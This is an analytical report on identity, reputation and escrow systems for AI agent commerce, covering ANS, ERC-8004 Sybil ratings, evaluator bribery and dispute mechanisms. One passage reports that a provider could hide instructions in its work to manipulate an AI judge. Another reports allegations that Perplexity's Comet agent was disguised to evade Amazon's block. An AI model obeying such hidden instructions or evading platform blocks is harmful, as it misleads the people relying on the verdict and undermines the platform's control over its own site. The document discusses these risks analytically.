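The log's operator computes a hash of every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry would change the final hash, which others have already saved. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry, the operator needs only 20 hashes.

ANS uses the same construction, but one company may run both the registration authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if the two collude. Their main remedy is to publish the final hash regularly on an independent ledger, so that the operator cannot alter earlier entries unnoticed. They also propose that one company register an agent and another keep the log. The DigiNotar case suggests that high-value uses should require at least one of these safeguards.

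Many small websites had no certificate because they would have had to buy one and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, issues certificates for free and automates the whole process. By January 2019 it had issued more than 538 million. ANS uses Let's Encrypt's automated procedure for proving control of a domain. Automation matters even more for agents than for websites, because every change to an agent's code requires a new registration. The fees for registering agents are still undecided.

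### Why agents have no such issuer yet

Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that safe dealings depend on. One reason these standards are missing is that nobody sets the rules for agents in open environments. On the web, a few browser makers can impose rules on every certificate authority, because an authority can sell few certificates once browsers stop trusting it. Each agent developer, however, decides which credentials its agent will accept, and an issuer has little reason to submit to strict audits before many agents require its certificates.

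An issuer for agents would also have more to check. A domain name stays the same for years, but an operator can copy an agent a thousand times, update it daily or have it start subagents for parts of a task. The issuer would have to decide which copies, versions and subagents need their own certificates.

### Rivals to ANS

Other proposals attach the agent to something other than a domain and a version.

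| System | What it ties the agent to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ANS | A domain name and a declared version | Which company owns the domain, unless the owner adds proof |
| Verifiable legal entity identifier | A registered company and a role | Agents of people and groups without such an identifier |
| Hardware-anchored registry | A security chip | Who is legally responsible |
| Web Bot Auth | A key that signs each web request | Who the agent's user is |

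The legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a company or other organization. Financial regulators introduced it after the 2008 crisis to identify the firms behind each trade. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system and has developed a signed credential version that software can check. A company can use this credential to sign others for particular roles, such as a purchasing manager. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on GLEIF's proposal to extend this to agents, so that a counterparty can see who sent an agent, what it can do and for how long. Of the four systems, this one comes closest to identifying whom A could sue. ANS could include the identifier, but its developers have postponed this, according to *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written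 news summary.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) ties each identity to a security chip containing a key that the chip's owner cannot copy. Within a registry, one chip can support only one identity, so a Sybil attack with a thousand identities needs a thousand chips. This makes the attack more expensive but still possible, since some of the accepted devices are inexpensive USB security keys. Agents without a chip can register at a lower level of trust. Drake calls the registry a "birth certificate office, not a police department" and does not require a human operator. A could therefore recognize the same machine again and still have nobody to hold responsible.

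Web Bot Auth lets websites identify agents without a central registry. An agent's operator publishes a public key under its own domain, and the agent signs each request it sends to a website. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so someone who intercepts it cannot use it on another site or after it expires. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. This works well for recognizing a known company's agent, but the website learns little when a valid signature comes from an unfamiliar domain.

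DNSid, like ANS, ties agents to domains. It comes from a division of Identity Digital, which runs domain name registries and so has an interest similar to GoDaddy's. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, one of the internet's designers, joined the division's advisory council in July 2026.

### Standards work in 2026

None of this is an agreed standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The drafts by Courtney and colleagues and by Drake both expired in mid-October 2026 without becoming IETF standards.

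*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that agent identity came up repeatedly at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. Two existing working groups, one on delegated access and one on the identity of running software, met jointly and discussed the difference between identifying a program and identifying one running copy of it. An exploratory session called AUDIT dealt with tracing what agents do on someone's behalf.

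In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on securing AI agents. In February, its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on a possible project to demonstrate how companies could use existing standards to identify and authorize agents. These steps concern guidance for companies and do not create an issuer.

### Revocation

Suppose a thief steals the private key of B's payment agent. B reports the theft, and the private authority revokes the certificate. The draft by Courtney and colleagues sets a target of less than five minutes for making the revocation visible. A counterparty that checks offline, with a saved receipt and a short-lived proof of status, may take up to 2 hours and 10 minutes to learn of it, according to Le Fil IA. An agent that closed one deal a minute could close 130 in that time.

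An attacker can also get around the online check by cutting A's agent off from the log, because the draft then has the agent fall back on weaker checks and record that it did so. Browsers have long had the same problem, since most load a page even if they get no answer about a certificate's status. The fallback may be reasonable for a small order, but for a $50,000 order A's agent should wait until it can reach the log.

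The web industry has increasingly dealt with slow revocation by making certificates expire sooner. Since March 2026, new website certificates have lasted at most 200 days, and from March 2029 the limit will be 47 days. Agents could use certificates that last hours, but then an outage at the issuer would soon stop honest agents from trading.

### Privacy

Online status checks also reveal who is dealing with whom, because the log's operator can see when A's agent looks up B's agent. Let's Encrypt shut down its online status service in 2025 partly because such requests could show which websites people visited. An offline check avoids this, but A's agent learns about revocations later.

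The consequences can be more serious for individuals. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays below a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services could link the agent's requests to one person, they could infer that person's health, finances and plans. Flanagan notes that a service can often confirm that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave it.

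A different identifier for each service would make such linking harder, but it would also make it harder to build a reputation that other services can use. Leaving the identity with an intermediary, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would be a compromise. ANS suits companies better than individuals here because its public log permanently records an agent's name and versions.

### Agents that nobody registers

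Registration is voluntary, and anyone can download a capable model and run an agent without registering it. An agent that works through a person's browser may look like that person to a website. ANS can help A recognize B's agent, but A cannot use it to determine whether an unregistered visitor is a fraudster, a hobbyist's agent or a human.

Firms can still make registration worthwhile by treating unregistered agents more cautiously. B might let anyone ask for a price but accept large orders only from agents with a verified company behind them. If many firms did this, serious traders would have good reason to register, much as website owners adopted certificates once browsers started warning about sites without them. This would mainly disadvantage small firms and individuals who cannot easily meet the requirements.

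### When platforms refuse agents

A platform that can recognize agents can also refuse them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser and evaded a technical block. It argued that agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to refuse them, and that Comet put customers' accounts at risk.

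Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same access as the user. It accused Amazon of wanting to keep shoppers in front of its advertisements. Amazon also sells through its own AI assistants, so it gains if rival agents stay out. Still, a shop must protect its customers' accounts, so it has a legitimate reason to want to know when software is operating them.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order later that month. If courts adopt the judge's reasoning, an agent will need the platform's consent as well as a mandate from its principal. An agent that identifies itself honestly will then be easy to block, which gives its developer a reason to disguise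 it. Identity systems will work better if platforms also promise not to turn away agents merely for competing with the platforms' own agents.

Cloudflare could affect access to far more sites, because it handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. It helped develop Web Bot Auth, and in 2025 it introduced a list of "signed agents" that its customers can let through. Critics objected that developers would have to apply to one private company for access to much of the web. They also noted that Cloudflare had begun selling a service for charging AI crawlers, so it stands to profit from controlling access.

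Cloudflare answers that website owners make the decision and that Web Bot Auth is an open protocol its competitors can also use. Without signatures, owners have to guess from network addresses and browsing patterns, and end up blocking useful agents along with harmful ones. The two companies' dispute over Perplexity's own traffic shows how much can depend on Cloudflare's judgment. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to evade websites' rules and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity said it was fetching pages in response to users' questions and that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it.

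An open protocol lets a website owner accept an agent that Cloudflare has not listed. But many owners never change the default settings, so an agent's access to their sites depends largely on which ones Cloudflare chooses. Publishing the criteria for its list and offering rejected developers an independent appeal would reduce that power while keeping the signatures.

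## Open registries and reputation scores: ERC-8004 on public blockchains

Cloudflare's list and a large ANS registry both give one company influence over which agents others recognize. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registers of AI agents, is meant to work without such a company. Its registers are programs on public blockchains, where anyone can list an agent and almost anyone can rate it.

### The three registers

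A public blockchain is a record that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone can read it, and anyone who pays a small fee can add to it, but nobody can quietly change old entries. People use it through accounts, each with its own private key. Creating an account is free and requires no name, so one person can have thousands.

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. The version that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 defines three registers and differs from the draft in several ways.

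| Register | What an entry holds | Who may write |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for the agent, its owner's account and a link to a file describing the agent | Anyone can add an agent, and only its owner or someone the owner authorizes can change the entry |
| Reputation | A number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and an optional link to evidence | Any account except those of the agent's owner and operators |
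| Validation | The result of an independent check of the agent's work | The validator that the agent's owner asked |

Suppose firm B lists an agent that sells servers. The entry links to a file that gives the agent's name, what it does and how to reach it, for example through A2A. Firm A's agent finds the entry, reads the ratings and places an order. After delivery, A's agent can post a rating. A can later withdraw the rating, but the record of it remains, and B can attach a reply, such as proof of a refund.

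An agent's entry is also a token that its owner can sell. The ratings are tied to the agent's number, so a fraudster could buy an agent with a good record and use it to cheat. As under ANS, B could also swap the agent's model unnoticed, and the agent would keep its ratings.

### Why the designers wanted no operator

ERC-8004 is meant to let agents from different organizations find and choose each other without relying on a common operator. Because the entries and ratings are on a blockchain, a marketplace owner cannot delete a competitor's entry, and an agent cannot delete a bad rating it has received.

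ERC-8004 also leaves the scoring to others. Under a pre-launch specification from Ethereum, many services are expected to compete in turning the public ratings into scores. In *ERC-8004*, a public discussion started by davidecrapis.eth, one participant warned that a single overall score would encourage monopoly. Another argued that trust depends on who is dealing with whom and about what, so no single score could suit everyone.

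In the first draft, reviewers also had to register, and a client could rate an agent only if the agent had authorized the client when accepting its task. Critics later objected in the *ERC-8004* discussion that authorization would not stop fake reviews and would only reduce the number of honest ones. B could authorize its own fake customers. The live version doesn't require reviewers to register or get authorization.

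The designers also considered requiring proof of payment with each rating. They decided against it because some services are free, some payments happen outside the blockchain, and they did not want to tie the standard to one payment system.

### Who has registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains from January 29 to May 13, 2026. It counted 173,473 agents: 32,343 on Ethereum, 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and 50,985 on Base. Fees on BSC and Base are much lower than on Ethereum.

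Most of these agents are only registry entries. On Ethereum, 3% had a valid file that listed at least one service, compared with 4% on BSC and 15% on Base. The study's abstract describes these services as live, but the study counted any service listed in a file, so the share of agents that would respond to a request may be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no link to a file. BSC had many valid files, but one trading-agent template accounted for 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on that chain.

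Ownership was concentrated on Ethereum and Base, where the top 1% of accounts held 58.5% and 54.9% of the agents, respectively. Platforms that register agents for their users explain part of this concentration. An account associated with the platform Nookplot, for example, received 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate accounts. On BSC, the top 1% of accounts held only 12.1% of the agents, but this figure may understate concentration because one person can own many accounts.

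Later data show the same pattern. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* counted about 34,000 agents on Ethereum by June 9, about 95% of which had never been rated. Agents rarely rated other agents. Ethereum's higher fees may discourage feedback, and agents may also deal with each other without recording anything on a blockchain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) summarizes a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations but little sign that agents outside a small group were operating.

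Xiong and colleagues found no validation register in use on any of the three chains. Its designers intended it for high-stakes work, where a validator might repeat the job with its own money at risk or rely on sealed hardware. Participants in the *ERC-8004* discussion have since said the register is still being revised. For now, buyers have only the seller's own description and the ratings to go on.

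### What the ratings are worth

The ratings are hard to compare because the register accepts almost any number under any label. Some reviewers enter a score out of 100, others a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. Even ratings with the same label can use different scales. On Ethereum, ratings labeled "review" include scores out of 5 and out of 100, so averaging a 4 and an 86 gives 45 even though both may be good ratings.

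A single new rating can also change a plain average to any target. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the average to *t*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero, and the register accepts far larger numbers.

Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the chain, included neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task as evidence of a real transaction. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for the payments directly. Agents often pay through x402, a standard for paying for web requests with digital dollars. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, but a buyer cannot tell from the register.

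Faking a reputation costs very little. For the median agent, one perfect rating was enough to raise its average to 90 out of 100, even if ratings were capped at 100. The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

So far, little money is at stake. The median agent on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70 in total. They did not study whether false ratings had cost anyone money. But the fee for a rating does not rise with the size of the sale, so an agent selling $20,000 worth of servers would be just as cheap to promote with false ratings.

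The designers knew that a plain average was unsafe, so the register's averaging function requires the caller to choose which reviewers to count. A's agent needs to know which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems the designers expected to rate reviewers did not exist yet.

Even honest ratings might not help much if language models misread them, as they seemed to do in the CoopEval games.

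### Finding Sybils by following the money

A new account needs some currency to pay its first fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funds to the account that sent them, then traced that account's first funds, and so on. If several reviewers' funds led back to the same source, the researchers flagged the whole group as Sybils. They ignored funding that came from programs on the blockchain and linked accounts across the three chains.

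| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The method can flag honest reviewers. If a thousand people buy currency at the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts, the exchange may be the first funder of every account, which would make the account holders look like Sybils. The same would happen if a firm funded accounts for its staff. The method can also miss careful fraudsters who fund each account from a different source. Xiong and colleagues give no error rate and do not discuss exchange accounts, so the percentages are best read as rough estimates.

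The evidence is stronger for some groups of accounts. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through the same program. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterward. On BSC, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain.

Ratings flagged as coming from accounts under common control can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. On BSC, they lowered the scores of agents that also had other feedback by a median of 9.1 points. A monitoring service that rates agents honestly from several accounts would also be flagged. On Ethereum, the pattern looks more like promotion. Flagged ratings went to 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a service, compared with 26.4% of all rated agents. Where these agents also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised their scores by a median of 15.9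 points.

### One owner with ten reviewers

Suppose B's agent has two ratings of 40 from disappointed buyers, and A's agent considers only sellers with an average of at least 90. The register rejects ratings from B's own account, so B opens new ones. If ratings cannot exceed 100, the number of perfect ratings B needs is

*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) = 2 × (90 − 40) / (100 − 90) = 10.

B uses an account that nobody connects with B to send a little currency to ten new accounts. Each new account rates B's agent 100, and the average rises to (80 + 1,000) / 12 = 90. At the median fee on Base, the ten ratings cost less than three cents. The table shows how different rules would change the score.

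| Rule | Score that A's agent sees | Who loses from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90 | Nobody is excluded |
| Median instead of average | 100 | Nobody is excluded |
| Proof of payment with each rating | 90 | Users of free services, buyers who pay by bank |
| Reviewers with the same first funder count as one | 60 | Honest buyers who share a funder |
| Only reviewers that A already knows | 40 | New reviewers and the sellers they rate |
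| One rating per verified firm and none from the seller | 40 | Anyone without a suitable credential |

Using the median rating protects against one extreme rating, but not against fake reviewers who outnumber the real ones. Requiring proof of payment fails because B's ten accounts can buy from B's own agent, and the money returns to B. Grouping accounts by funder works better, but B can get around it by funding them from ten different places.

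A could count only ratings from reviewers it already knows, which the register allows today. This works if the two disappointed buyers are among them. Otherwise A sees no rating, and a good new seller has no way to get A's attention.

Requiring every reviewer to prove which company it belongs to is the most reliable general remedy. The register could then trace B's ten accounts to B and reject them, so B would have to set up more companies or pay other firms for praise. However, somebody has to issue the credentials and can refuse to do so, which brings back the kind of intermediary that the designers wanted to avoid. Individuals and small projects without a registered company could no longer leave reviews, and reviewers might have to reveal whom they buy from.

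### Moltbook

A central operator can have the same problem if it does not limit registration. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had one operator and a points system called karma. Its 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the ratio was so high because anyone could register millions of agents with a short script. People could also post as agents themselves, because Moltbook did not check whether an account belonged to an AI.

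Researchers at Wiz, a security company, could count the owners only because Moltbook had left its database open to the public. The database contained every agent's login keys, so an attacker could have taken over the accounts with the most karma and used their reputations. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's report.

Moltbook had the information it needed to limit each owner to a few agents. For ERC-8004, nobody holds a list of who owns which agents. This protects users from a leak like Moltbook's, but it is also why Xiong and colleagues had to infer common ownership from payments.

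### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide empty entries. They also recommend giving each label a fixed unit and range, and basing the default score on a median or similar method that limits each reviewer's influence, since one account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Some developers have already made such changes in their own versions. Helixa, for example, ignores the raw average and computes its own score for agents on Base.

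These changes would make the ratings easier to use with little loss of openness. To deter someone like B, Xiong and colleagues suggest tying ratings to real transactions and making it more expensive to influence ratings as more money depends on them. For example, a reviewer could put down a deposit and lose it if a dispute showed the rating to be false. They would also apply limits to each principal instead of each account. Someone would then have to judge the disputes and decide which accounts belong to the same principal.

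The current evidence field does not help, because reviewers can enter anything in it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a supposed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence. The register would have to check that the payment was made. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), an escrow proposal, could supply records of completed jobs, although B could still hire itself.

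A participant in the forum discussion proposed that agents, too, should put down a deposit that grows with the value of the tasks they accept. Ten thousand fake agents would then need ten thousand deposits, but an honest newcomer with little money would also find it harder to start.

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised their paper after receiving the team's comments. They do not report what the team said or whether it plans to adopt the repairs. They have not tested any of the repairs. The specification already warned that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents, and left the defense to outside scoring services. If most buyers came to rely on one such service, its owner could decide which agents they see, even though anyone could still read the underlying ratings.

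### Reputation kept by a company

The credit bureau Experian takes the opposite approach with Agent Trust, a service it announced in April (Experian, 2026). The service verifies consumers and links them to their devices and AI agents. When an agent wants to buy something, Experian issues a token that confirms the identity and assesses the risk of fraud. Experian also keeps a registry that updates each agent's trust score based on its behavior and other warning signs. Visa, Cloudflare and the payment company Skyfire are partners. Experian later added Akamai, which, like Cloudflare, handles traffic for many websites.

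Experian has better data for this purpose than a public register. It already verifies people's identities for lenders and shops, so it can recognize that a hundred agents belong to one person. A fraudster posing as a hundred customers would need a hundred identities that pass Experian's checks. Experian can also use signs of fraud that nobody would want to publish on a blockchain.

The service helps a shop judge a consumer's buying agent, whereas most ERC-8004 ratings assess selling agents. A wants to know whether B's selling agent will deliver. Experian has not published results showing how well its scores predict fraud by agents.

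theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* criticizes the power that such scores give a private company. Its author objects that owners cannot inspect the scoring model or appeal a low score. Network companies such as Cloudflare can check the token before a request reaches the shop, so a shop may never learn which customers it lost. The author promotes a competing approach and has an interest in the criticism, but Experian's announcement does not describe any way to contest a score.

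An error in an agent's reputation score matters more as more shops use the same score. If one shop wrongly rejects an agent, the agent's owner can buy elsewhere, but an error in a shared registry affects the agent at every shop that uses it. US law gives consumers the right to see and dispute their credit files. Agents' scores need a similar safeguard, since a low score could keep an agent's owner from buying.

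theCUBE Research's author proposes signed credentials that a shop can check itself, a public log of downgrades and a published scoring method. Credentials would reduce the dependence on one registry, but they reveal little about an agent's past conduct. A public log would expose honest owners along with dishonest ones, and a fully published method would help fraudsters adapt. Owners could instead receive the reasons for a downgrade privately, while an outside auditor inspects the model. A shop can also make mistakes less costly by asking an agent with a low score for a deposit or its owner's confirmation before turning it away.

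## Escrow and compensation for agent work: the Agentic Risk Standard

A reputation score can help firm A avoid a bad seller, but it cannot return A's money. Suppose A's agent hires firm B's agent to write a market study for a fee of 100. The work costs B 60, and the study is worth 150 to A. If A pays first, B earns 100 by delivering nothing and only 40 by doing the work. If B delivers first, A gains 150 by keeping the study without paying and only 50 by paying. If the firms are strangers who expect no further business and cannot easily sue each other, whichever must go first has reason to refuse the deal, even though it would leave them 90 better off in total.

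Escrow lets A and B trade, because A pays before B starts but B receives the fee only if the study passes. On a blockchain, the escrow service can be a smart contract, a program that holds money and releases it according to fixed rules. An evaluator still has to decide whether the study passes.

### How a job runs under ARS

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which builds escrow into a complete procedure for agent work. The paper argues that better training makes an agent's failures rarer but cannot rule them out, so users also need a fixed remedy for those that occur.

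Two of the seven authors work for t54.ai, whose repository hosts the ARS code. A third works on the Agent Commerce Protocol, an escrow system run by Virtuals, a platform for creating and trading AI agents. Both t54.ai and Virtuals stand to gain if agents settle their payments this way. The other four authors are at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and Stanford University.

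The market study would go through these steps:

1. Agreement: the two agents exchange drafts until they agree on the task, the fee, the acceptance criteria and the deadlines. Both sign a hash of the final text. Every later step must include the same hash, so neither side can substitute other terms.
2. Fee locked: A pays the 100 into an escrow vault.
3. Work: B's agent writes the study and submits a signed reference to it.
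4. Evaluation: an evaluator compares the study with the acceptance criteria and records a pass or a fail.
5. Release or refund: the vault pays B after a pass and A after a fail.
6. Claim: if the job was insured, A can claim compensation for a covered loss. The job then closes.

Each state allows only a few actions. For example, B's agent cannot submit work until the fee is in the vault, and the vault cannot pay anyone until the evaluator has decided. ARS relies on a separate mandate to establish whether A's agent had permission to buy the study.

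### Jobs that hand over money first

A risks only its fee on the market study. Other jobs, such as trading or currency exchange, require the agent to control the user's money before anyone can check the result. Escrow for the fee doesn't cover the much larger sum the agent might lose. ARS therefore adds an underwriter, a party that takes on the risk of a loss in return for a premium.

In an example from Hua and colleagues, a user named Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars and agrees to a $2 fee. The underwriter asks Andy for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 in collateral. Once both have paid, the system releases the $10, and the provider exchanges it through a bank and submits the receipt. If the evaluator finds a failure that the policy covers, the provider may forfeit its collateral, and Andy can claim his loss up to an agreed limit.

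If the whole $10 disappeared, the collateral would cover $1 and the underwriter would pay $9. A $0.20 premium covers that payout only if such a loss happens no more than about once in 45 jobs. The underwriter therefore has a strong reason to investigate the provider, and it can spread the cost over many customers.

Insurance is optional. If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can continue only after Andy himself, not his assistant agent, accepts the full risk. The assistant also needs a second signature from either Andy or the underwriter to release the $10.

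### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which the client hands over money first. The median amount was about $55, though a few were far larger, and providers failed 15% of the time on average. The underwriter demanded more collateral from riskier providers. To set the premium, it multiplied the chance of failure by the amount the collateral didn't cover, then added a markup. For a $100 job with a 15% chance of failure and $40 in collateral, the premium would be 0.15 × $60 = $9 before the markup.

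Simulated users estimated risk based on a provider's last 100 jobs and bought insurance if their expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90% of the time when the amount was negligible, but only 10% when it equaled the full sum. After a refusal, half of the users went ahead uninsured and the rest canceled.

With no markup on premiums, users chose insurance for 44.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%. With a markup of 100%, they chose it for 12.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. The underwriter lost 1,412 with no markup and made its largest profit, 9,431, with a markup of 60%. Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a markup to survive. The loss of 1,412 is weak evidence for this. The underwriter in that test knew every provider's risk exactly and its premiums matched its expected payouts, so the loss was bad luck. A markup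 is still sensible as a reserve against such losses.

Misjudging risk was far more expensive. An underwriter that overlooked all risk charged nothing, insured 82% of jobs and lost 67,483. Users' losses also fell the most, by up to 91%, in settings with such lax underwriters, because the simulated underwriter kept paying claims after its money ran out. A real one would have gone bankrupt and left users unpaid.

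Collateral also prevented some failures, because risky providers refused to post it and users then canceled. This removed 12–23% of failures in the tests of different markups. The paper gives conflicting figures for underwriters that misjudge risk. It gives about 19% as the highest reduction but reports 40–42% for other settings.

The reductions in users' losses don't count the premiums users paid. Without a markup, premiums roughly equal the underwriter's payouts, so insured users as a group gain mainly from the collateral that failed providers forfeit. Hua and colleagues also chose the failure rates and users' reactions themselves, without trying to match real markets. Most importantly, the simulation always reveals whether a job succeeded. It doesn't model evaluators who make mistakes or take bribes, or providers who submit bad work in the hope that it will pass.

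### When cheating pays

Suppose B can submit a worthless study at no cost, and the evaluator passes it with probability *q*. Assume for now that the evaluator always passes honest work. The table shows B's average profit with and without a deposit of 100 that B forfeits if its work fails.

| | No deposit | Deposit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Worthless work | 100*q* | 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 200*q* − 100 |
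| Cheating pays if | *q* is above 0.4 | *q* is above 0.7 |

ARS requires no deposit for jobs that risk only the fee, so the market study falls in the first column. An evaluator that approves half of all worthless studies would make cheating profitable.

A deposit of 500 would raise the threshold to 0.9, so a larger deposit can compensate for a lenient evaluator. But it also increases an honest provider's losses if the evaluator sometimes rejects good work. If the evaluator wrongly fails 10% of honest studies, an honest provider's average profit falls to 20 with a deposit of 100. With a deposit of 500, the provider loses 20 on average and would turn the job down.

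### One evaluator decides

Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol leaves this decision to specialized evaluator agents. Virtuals then worked with Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation to turn its system into ERC-8183, a proposed open standard. Under the draft, a job is open, funded, submitted or finished, and only the evaluator can mark it completed. If the evaluator rejects the work or the deadline passes, the client gets a refund.

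The standard has no arbitration or dispute procedure, as the software company Ethernal points out, so developers have to add their own. In the public discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues, one participant asked why clients cannot release the money themselves, which would be faster and more private when nobody disputes the work.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in agent commerce, identifies four ways to corrupt the evaluation. A provider can bribe the evaluator. One attacker can register many fake evaluators, so that one of them is likely to get the job. The same owner can secretly run both the provider and the evaluator. An attacker can also interfere with the assignment so that its own evaluator is chosen. The review bases these risks on protocol documents and cites no theft that happened this way.

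Its proposed remedies include bonds that dishonest evaluators forfeit, randomly selected panels, and monitoring for unusual approval patterns. If an attacker controls 20% of the evaluators, a single randomly chosen evaluator is corrupt 20% of the time, while a panel of three has a corrupt majority 10.4% of the time. But a panel costs more, and it gives no protection if the attacker can cheaply register enough evaluators to control most of the pool.

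The blockchain World Chain adopted ERC-8183 in March 2026 and can restrict the evaluator's role to verified humans, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*. This makes fake evaluators harder to create, but a verified human can still take a bribe.

### How large the evaluator's bond must be

B saves 60 by not doing the work, so it would pay the evaluator up to 60 for a guaranteed pass. Suppose the evaluator keeps the bribe either way but loses its bond if someone discovers the fraud. Its expected loss exceeds a bribe of 60 only if the bond is greater than 60 divided by the chance of discovery.

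| Chance of discovery | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 10% | 600 |

An evaluator that judges 50 such jobs at once could collect 3,000 in bribes and lose its bond only once. Deterring it would take a bond of more than 3,000 even if discovery were certain. Future income from honest evaluations would reduce the required bond somewhat.

The limit of 60 also applies only if B plans the bribe before starting. Once B has submitted a worthless study and has a deposit of 100 at stake, a pass is worth 200 to B, because it brings in the fee and saves the deposit. A dishonest evaluator could demand the same amount from an honest provider by threatening to reject good work. Bonds deter bribery and extortion only if someone can recognize a wrong verdict.

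### Challenges, proofs and arbitrators

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that the provider post a bond. Its work is then presumed good unless the client challenges it within a set period by posting a matching bond. If software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Errors discovered after that period still count against the provider's reputation.

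Most jobs would then need no panel, which keeps costs down. But the client has to notice the problem in time and have money for a bond. If A could recover its fee of 100 by winning a challenge but would lose a bond of 100 by losing, it should challenge only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 50%. The cost of preparing the case raises that threshold. A panel of AI agents can also agree on the wrong verdict, since models often make the same mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a provider could hide instructions in its work to manipulate an AI judge. They have not tested the procedure.

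Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, would release the money only after the agent proves what it did. For example, a shopping agent could provide a cryptographic record showing that a shop's website returned an order confirmation. The requirements rise with the value of the job:

- Below about $10, a simple receipt is enough.
- Between $10 and $1,000, the agent needs a full proof of its exchanges with websites and AI models.
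- Above $1,000, the system asks for several independent witnesses or proof from sealed hardware, and it can add a challenge period.

Such evidence works well for an order confirmation. For a market study, it can prove that the agent consulted a certain website and ran a certain model, but not that the conclusions are sound.

Goenka and colleagues, who are affiliated with the project behind TessPay, assessed TessPay's security by reasoning through four attacks and did not measure a running system. They argue that an intruder in the component that checks proofs would obtain only records, because a separate component holds the keys to the money. This seems too optimistic, since the component that checks proofs also triggers the payments.

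In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) favor human institutions. A smart contract can apply a fixed rule, but many contracts depend on what is reasonable or whether someone acted in good faith. They note that Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, included arbitrators in his design. Arbitration bodies could apply their existing rules of evidence and remedies to disputes between agents.

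For this to work, someone must be able to trace each agent to a responsible person or organization. The parties also need a reliable record of their terms, the governing law and each agent's authority. McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association and Fisher heads Integra Ledger, which provides blockchain records for legal documents, so both would benefit from their proposal. They report no arbitrated disputes between agents.

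Xu (2026) takes the opposite view in *The Agent Economy*, arguing that because nobody can sue an agent, the smart contract should serve as agreement, escrow agent and court at once. Xu's example is a computation whose result the program can verify without judgment. The argument is much weaker for a market study, which requires judgment, and A may be able to sue firm B even though it cannot sue B's agent.

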